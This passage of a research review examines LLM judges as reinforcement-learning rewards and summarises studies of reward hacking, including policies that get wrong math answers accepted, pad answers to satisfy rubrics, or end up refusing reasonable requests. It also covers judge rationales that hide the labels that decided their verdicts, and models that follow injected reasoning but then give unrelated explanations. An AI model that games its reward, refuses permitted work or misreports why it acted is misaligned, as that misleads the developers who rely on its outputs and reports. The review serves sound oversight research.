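Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical to its effectiveness. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation, which is that a small judge trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning may inherit its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one also works on the other. A judge that develops its own reasoning would have different weaknesses, and tricks that exploit those would score poorly with the gold-standard judge. The policies' success against GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the traces, suggests that at least some of the weaknesses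 are common to many judges. Training a judge on another strong model's traces, then checking whether policies trained against it still score well with gpt-oss-120b, would test this explanation.

The researchers' reading of the outputs is enough to show that the Llama policy ended up refusing reasonable requests. But they report no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the answers improved during the first several hundred steps, before the scores rose sharply. Blind human ratings at regular intervals could show whether any of the policies became more useful and when they stopped improving. They would also show whether the early peaks with non-reasoning judges reflected real improvement.

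Human raters would probably notice a pointless refusal, but they can miss subtler problems. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) cites research showing that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing to people without making them more correct. To catch such errors, raters would need the time and expertise to check factual claims.

### Tests against known correct answers

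Math problems have known answers, so policies can be evaluated on them without a gold-standard judge. Wang trained small policies on GSM8K word problems, using a judge's approval as the reward and the known answers only for evaluation. The judges saw no reference answer and gave a yes/no verdict without reasoning. The table shows results for a 0.5B policy before training and after 150 steps. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

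| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The judges accepted more answers in every case, but the policy did not become more accurate. This policy also showed no clear improvement with the true answers as the reward, so the lack of progress may be due to the policy or the short training run. Accuracy fell under weaker judges, which is clearer evidence of harm. A larger 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points with the true answers as the reward, but did not detectably improve with any judge.

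More accurate judges were generally harder to hack. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the extent of hacking. Static accuracy therefore helps somewhat to predict how well a judge will work as a reward, at least for judges without special training. The correlation estimate is imprecise because each pairing had only two to four runs.

The policies in Wang's study could get wrong answers accepted without elaborate tricks. In one answer that the 7B judge accepted, the policy worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that checked the addition could catch this error, but Wang did not test judges that reason.

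In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K using their own verdicts as the reward, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Neither prompting the judge to recompute the answer nor using stronger judges closed this gap. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, even though all three had to agree.

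Having the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the policy's kept false approvals at zero throughout training. An early experiment with GPT-4 by Zheng and colleagues also suggested that this helps. The method is harder to apply to essays, because a good essay need not resemble the judge's own.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. This judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b, which Liu, Yu and colleagues' policies had deceived. They evaluated the trained policies with a panel of three frontier judges from different companies.

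The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

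This is only indirect evidence for reasoning. The stronger judge is a reasoning model and the weaker one is not, but the two also differ in size and training.

A more accurate judge also couldn't make up for poor criteria. When judging medical answers with the rubric, the panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material even when some of it was wrong.

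The panel's verdicts matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. Using models from three companies also makes the results less dependent on any one judge. But Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel could share weaknesses with the training judges, and Zhou's results show that judges from different families can accept the same wrong answers.

They also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric it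 was given.

### Watching for reward hacking and updating the judge

Researchers can study reward hacking more directly by giving a judge a known flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments with eight planted biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An auditing agent with no access to the judge identified all six hacked runs. Policies took longer to find biases that were less connected to the task, so a short training run may miss a flaw that a longer one would expose.

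Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest updating the judge as the policy changes, for example by training it on the policy's adversarial outputs. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) tests a related approach, in which a judge learns to distinguish the policy's answers from reference answers and continues training alongside the policy. When used as the only reward, this judge matched or beat rewards based on checking answers in arithmetic, code and chemistry. The policy's grant abstracts also fooled human experts more often than abstracts from strong frontier models did. This suggests the policy's abstracts closely resemble real ones, but a convincing abstract can still describe a poor research plan.

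## Tests of whether written rationales explain the verdict

If a policy has begun to exploit a judge, the judge's written rationales might show developers that bad answers are earning high scores for bad reasons. This only works if the rationales describe what determined the scores.

A rationale is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the verdict. It is sound if its reasons are good reasons for the verdict, whether or not they caused it. Suppose a judge compares two answers to the bookstore problem, the correct $280 and an incorrect $295. If the judge picks $280 because that answer is labeled as written by an expert, but explains that $100, $90 and $90 add up to $280, its rationale is sound but not faithful. If it picks $280 because that answer has a bulleted list, and gives that as its reason, its rationale is faithful but not sound.

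Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but a justification written afterwards, like GPT-4's arithmetic in the bookstore case, cannot. The justification may still accurately describe what led to the verdict, but an experimenter has to test that separately.

### Swapping an irrelevant label

To test whether a rationale is faithful, an experimenter needs to know something that influenced the verdict. In a cue-swap experiment, the experimenter labels two answers, for example one as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and asks the judge for a verdict with a reason. The experimenter then swaps the labels and asks again, keeping the answers and their order the same. If the judge switches to the answer now labeled 2025, the label decided the verdict, and a faithful rationale would mention it.

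*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations of factual topics, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Each model had to give the number of the better answer, then a brief reason. The experiment therefore tested justifications written after the verdict, although the paper discusses them alongside research on chain-of-thought reasoning.

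On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. The table gives such differences in percentage points. A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
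| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human expert or unknown source | 18 | – | – | – |

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference between two totals, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. With rates of 72% and 42%, anywhere from 30 to 86 of the 100 verdicts could have changed.

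None of the rationales mentioned a label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The date must have determined GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30 of the ELI5 pairs, so a faithful judge would have mentioned the date in at least 30% of its rationales.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a later, larger study, tested six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Its prompt again required the verdict before the reason. GPT-4o's results are nearly identical in the two papers, so the later study seems to extend the earlier one rather than replicate it.

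The table shows results on the LitBench stories for three kinds of label: date (2025 or 1950), source (human or language model) and education (educated or uneducated). Shifts are in percentage points, and mentions are the percentage of rationales that refer to the label.

| Judge | Date, shift | Date, mentions | Source, shift | Source, mentions | Education, shift | Education, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
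| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

In every case, the label decided the verdict much more often than the judge mentioned the label. Age labels also affected verdicts without being mentioned. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 29 points towards authors labelled as old, but none of the six judges mentioned age in a rationale about a story.

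The results on factual questions fit the paper's title less well. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 57%, with verdict shifts of 37 and 32 points. Because these rates exceed the shifts, both judges could have mentioned the date every time it decided a verdict, but the totals do not show whether they mentioned it on those items. The same two judges mentioned education in 58% and 76% of their rationales. The other four judges never mentioned the date on ELI5.

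Mentioning a label does not prove that it influenced the verdict either, since a judge can mention a label to set it aside. Gemma and Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their ELI5 rationales, yet their verdicts showed almost no net shift. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

The wording of the prompt may explain why some rationales didn't mention the labels. Judges were asked why the chosen answer was better, not what had influenced them, and a label is not a quality of the answer. Some labels may also be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date. A judge might therefore be justified in using the date, but should still mention it in the rationale.

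### A causal study of judges rating summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared justifications written after the verdict with reasons written before it. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which chose the better of two summaries or declared a tie. In most tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was the natural verdict.

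The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences from the document. They also tried swapped labels, placebo labels that sounded credible but carried no information, and no labels. Because the texts stayed the same, any consistent change had to come from the labels.

One study compared three prompts. The baseline prompt called for a verdict and then a short explanation. The second instructed the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, required the judge to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes. The scores determined the verdict.

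In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The table shows the range across the five judges.

| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that matched the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| Criteria | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone produced a similar pattern. Telling the judge to consider criteria made it easier to sway, while making it collect evidence first almost removed the effect. However, the criteria prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may never have written out its assessment of the criteria before deciding.

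Proof-Before-Preference also made the judges declare ties on 82% to 94% of pairs without labels, compared with almost none under the baseline prompt. With so many ties, the judges had little room to be swayed. Ties were appropriate for paraphrases, but these tests do not show whether the judges can still pick the better of two unequal summaries.

The measurements of the explanations themselves are less convincing. For pairs on which the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations written with and without labels. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers and calculated

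(1 − cosine similarity)/2,

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. The averages were about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By this formula, 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts would normally have a positive similarity, so the figures or the formula may be wrong. In the padding test, the same measure never exceeded 0.28.

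Another measure was how often an explanation resembled the label's description more than the opposite description. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43. An explanation unrelated to either description would score 0.5 on average, so these results are weak evidence that the labels shaped the explanations. The study reports no confidence intervals.

Even with better measurements, this design would not test faithfulness directly. Tapwal and colleagues require stability under a change of label for an explanation to count as reliable. But a judge that switches to the answer with the expert label, and says the label was the reason, fails their test even though its rationale is faithful.

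### Can a trace be faithful without naming the cue?

Cue-swap studies treat a rationale's failure to mention a label as evidence that the rationale is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any explanation in words has to compress a much more complicated computation. They argue that a rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete but still give reasons that affected the answer.

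The experiments tested reasoning that models wrote before answering questions, rather than reasoning by AI judges. The researchers added hints to the prompts, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When three small models switched their answers to the hinted option, the researchers' classifier marked at least 80% of the accompanying reasoning traces in every setting as not mentioning the hint.

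They then replaced those traces with "..." to test whether the answers depended on them. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases the trace contributed to the answer, but it could still have omitted the reason the model chose that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one small Gemma model given the professor hint, that chance reached almost 90% at k = 16. They argue that the model had often left the hint out for brevity, since it could mention the hint in other samples.

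This result is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever a trace can mention the hint. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, but a developer who reads only one of them has a 13% chance of seeing a mention. For the other two small models, the chance of at least one mention stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

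Their causal mediation analysis supports the objection better. It measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace by pairing prompts with traces from different prompts. The numbers below are invented.

| Hint in the prompt | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 0.40 |
| No | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

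The direct effect of the hint is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The indirect effect, which passes through the trace, is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. In the actual experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The results were less uniform for Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, for which the indirect effect was negative when the hint was in metadata.

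The hint can therefore change the answer by changing which reasons the model comes up with. Similarly, a label attributing an answer to an expert might lead a judge to find more merits in that answer, and those merits might settle the verdict. The judge's rationale would include the immediate cause of the verdict but not the bias behind it, which a developer checking for bias needs to know about.

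The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' two studies wrote their rationales after the verdict, so the mediation argument cannot apply to those rationales. The point about compression can still apply, because the judges had room for only a brief explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it missed 69% of all the traces that mentioned it. They repeated, using only traces with no words from the hint, the tests that removed traces or individual reasoning steps, and reached the same conclusions.

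### Models that follow injected reasoning but don't report it

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the reasoning traces of three models. For example, they asked the models to name the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a reason to leave him out. An extreme reason was that the model hated humans and Einstein was human, and a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

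The models usually followed the injected reason, but when asked why Einstein was missing, they often gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. The table gives percentages for 50 questions.

| Model | Kept the item, extreme reason | Disclosed the reason, extreme | Kept the item, plausible reason | Disclosed the reason, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 43.6 | 35.3 |
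| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 14.2 |

The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 answers with injected reasoning, which would include answers that still listed the item (Einstein, for example) and so had no omission to explain. If R1 disclosed the plausible reason only when it had left the item out, it did so in about 63% of those answers (35.3/56.4). The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

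Hao and colleagues also found that internal activity associated with deception and flattery was strong while the models gave unrelated explanations. This correlation does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone.

Like Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, this one shows that text in a trace can change the output. The two papers disagree about what to infer when an explanation omits the cause, partly because they discuss different kinds of explanation. Zaman and Srivastava defend reasoning that comes before the answer, while Hao and colleagues show that a later explanation can omit even a reason written plainly in the trace. If judges behave the same way, a developer should read the original trace rather than ask for a justification afterwards. The trace is still not a complete record, and reasoning-like text in a candidate answer can mislead a judge that copies it into its own reasoning.

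### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's reasons

An experimenter can assess whether a rationale is sound without knowing what caused the verdict, but needs a standard for good reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, use the reasons that human annotators gave for their preferences as the standard in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, and call their measure Rationale Consistency.

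They started with HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with preferences and comments from experts. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into separate, specific points and removed vague or repeated ones. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. For each pair, the judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict, so the test covers reasons written before the verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, which prevents a single broad remark from earning credit for several. For one pair, the result is

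(total score of the best one-to-one matching) / (number of human reasons),

and Rationale Consistency is the average over all pairs.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred response B, noting that response A omitted the product name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini chose B. o3's rationale matched three of the four human points, including the length violation, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini credited B for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

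The same difference appeared across the benchmark. o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower Rationale Consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

The ranking of judges does not seem to depend much on which model does the matching, since scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 were almost the same. The ranking also stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

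A judge with good reasons can still score low, because it gets no credit for a real flaw that the annotators missed. The limit of five reasons also makes a perfect score impossible on some pairs, since five reasons can match at most 71% of seven human points. People, too, may decide first and find reasons later. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and their results show no such pretence.

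### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead measure "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts that come with an unsound rationale. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one reply is sympathetic while the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because its bulleted list is easier to scan.

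Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference rationale for each pair, combining the human comments for HelpSteer3. It then checked whether the judge's rationale identified the main reasons in the reference. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts with unsound reasons for four models, without and then with thinking.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5 → 11.7 | 10.3 → 3.4 | 19.6 → 6.9 |
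| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 → 12.5 | 9.4 → 5.1 | 14.5 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 → 34.9 | 27.4 → 19.3 | 44.8 → 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 29.5 | 13.9 → 18.9 | 24.0 → 26.2 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces the problem, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception on all three benchmarks. The Qwen versions were also trained separately, so the difference between them is not due to thinking alone. On HelpSteer3, thinking changed the accuracy of these judges by at most 1.6 points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

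For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, Gemini 3 Pro was given the correct verdict and wrote the reference rationale to support it. This is a weakness when a label records one person's debatable choice, because the judge then has to guess a justification that was written after the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rates of unsound reasons (1.6% to 5.6%), as expected, since it both wrote the references and did the checking. Lai and colleagues report that human annotators supported its decisions as a checker, and they acknowledge that a preference can have more than one valid reason.

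### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict lowered Rationale Consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing.

After training, the judge cited less specific evidence. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. It also wrote more comments about style and more claims that nobody could check against the answers. The researchers think this happened because careful checking takes work but adds little reward if easier cues lead to the same verdict.

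Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a 14B Qwen3 judge. Training on verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. For an 8B judge, that share fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Both groups changed the reward so that a right verdict was no longer enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the verdict, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, by a score for the reasons. The second score is average precision:

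(1/H) · Σ P(k), summed over every position k where the judge's reason matches a human one.

H is the number of human reasons, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match one of them. The score adds up P(k) at each matching reason and divides the sum by H. If the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29, so the judge scores higher when it puts the important reasons first. If the verdict is wrong, the total reward is zero.

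The table compares this reward with one for the verdict alone. The starting models and training method were the same.

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The 30B judge's scores of 87.1% and 82.0% are the best in the paper's comparison, though on JudgeBench it leads the next best judge by 0.6 points, or about two pairs. Its gain over verdict-only training is larger, at 22 pairs, of which twelve were knowledge questions and eight were code.

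Lai and colleagues use a simpler rule. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a checking model accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. They used gpt-oss-120b as the checking model because Gemini 3 Pro would have cost too much to run throughout training. The table shows the results for the 14B judge, in percent.

| Training | HelpSteer3, accuracy | HelpSteer3, unsound | RewardBench 2, accuracy | RewardBench 2, unsound | PPE Preference, accuracy | PPE Preference, unsound |
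|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| Verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| Verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

The judges also produced better policies when the researchers used them as rewards. A policy trained with the 14B R-Align judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy scored 69.1% instead of 62.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. AI judges score Arena-Hard, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' manipulative policy did very well on it, so the R-Align results on questions with known answers are more informative. The R-Align policy scored 2.4 points higher than the verdict-only policy on the 2025 AIME and 3.2 points higher on a science test, but 0.7 lower on code. It scored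 slightly below the model it was trained from on all of these tests.

Lai and colleagues argue that the soundness of a judge's reasons predicts how useful the judge will be for training. On HelpSteer3, the share of items where a judge gave both the right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the policy trained with that judge, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but very poor reasons, and whose policy collapsed. Based on the paper's figures for the other six judges, the correlation is 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy alone.

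### Faithful reasons or better-looking ones

These results show that training can bring a judge's reasons closer to a reference and make its verdicts more accurate, but not that the reasons determine the verdicts. Neither group changed or removed a judge's reasons to see whether the verdict would change, and neither repeated a cue-swap test after training.

The higher accuracy is consistent with more faithful reasons, because both judges write their reasons before their verdicts and better reasons could lead to better verdicts. But reference reasons also give a judge more to learn from than labels do, as rationales did for Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' verifiers. The judge could become more accurate by learning from them and still leave some influences on its verdict out of its rationale.

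A judge can write good reasons and still give a verdict that contradicts them. This happened in a failed experiment in which Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict solved that problem, but a judge can still earn the combined reward by getting both right without basing one on the other.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the training data. With the combined reward, Rationale Consistency rose from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, whose comments supplied the training signal, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing. The judge may have learned more about which points HelpSteer3's annotators tend to raise than about how to examine answers well in general.

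A direct test would reverse a reason that seems decisive in a trained judge's list, then let the judge continue to its verdict. If the reason mattered, the verdict should change more often than when a minor reason is reversed. Repeating the test on a judge trained only on verdicts would show whether rewarding the reasons strengthens the connection between reasons and verdict. A cue-swap test on the same judges would show whether that training also makes them better at naming influences that the reference reasons never mention.
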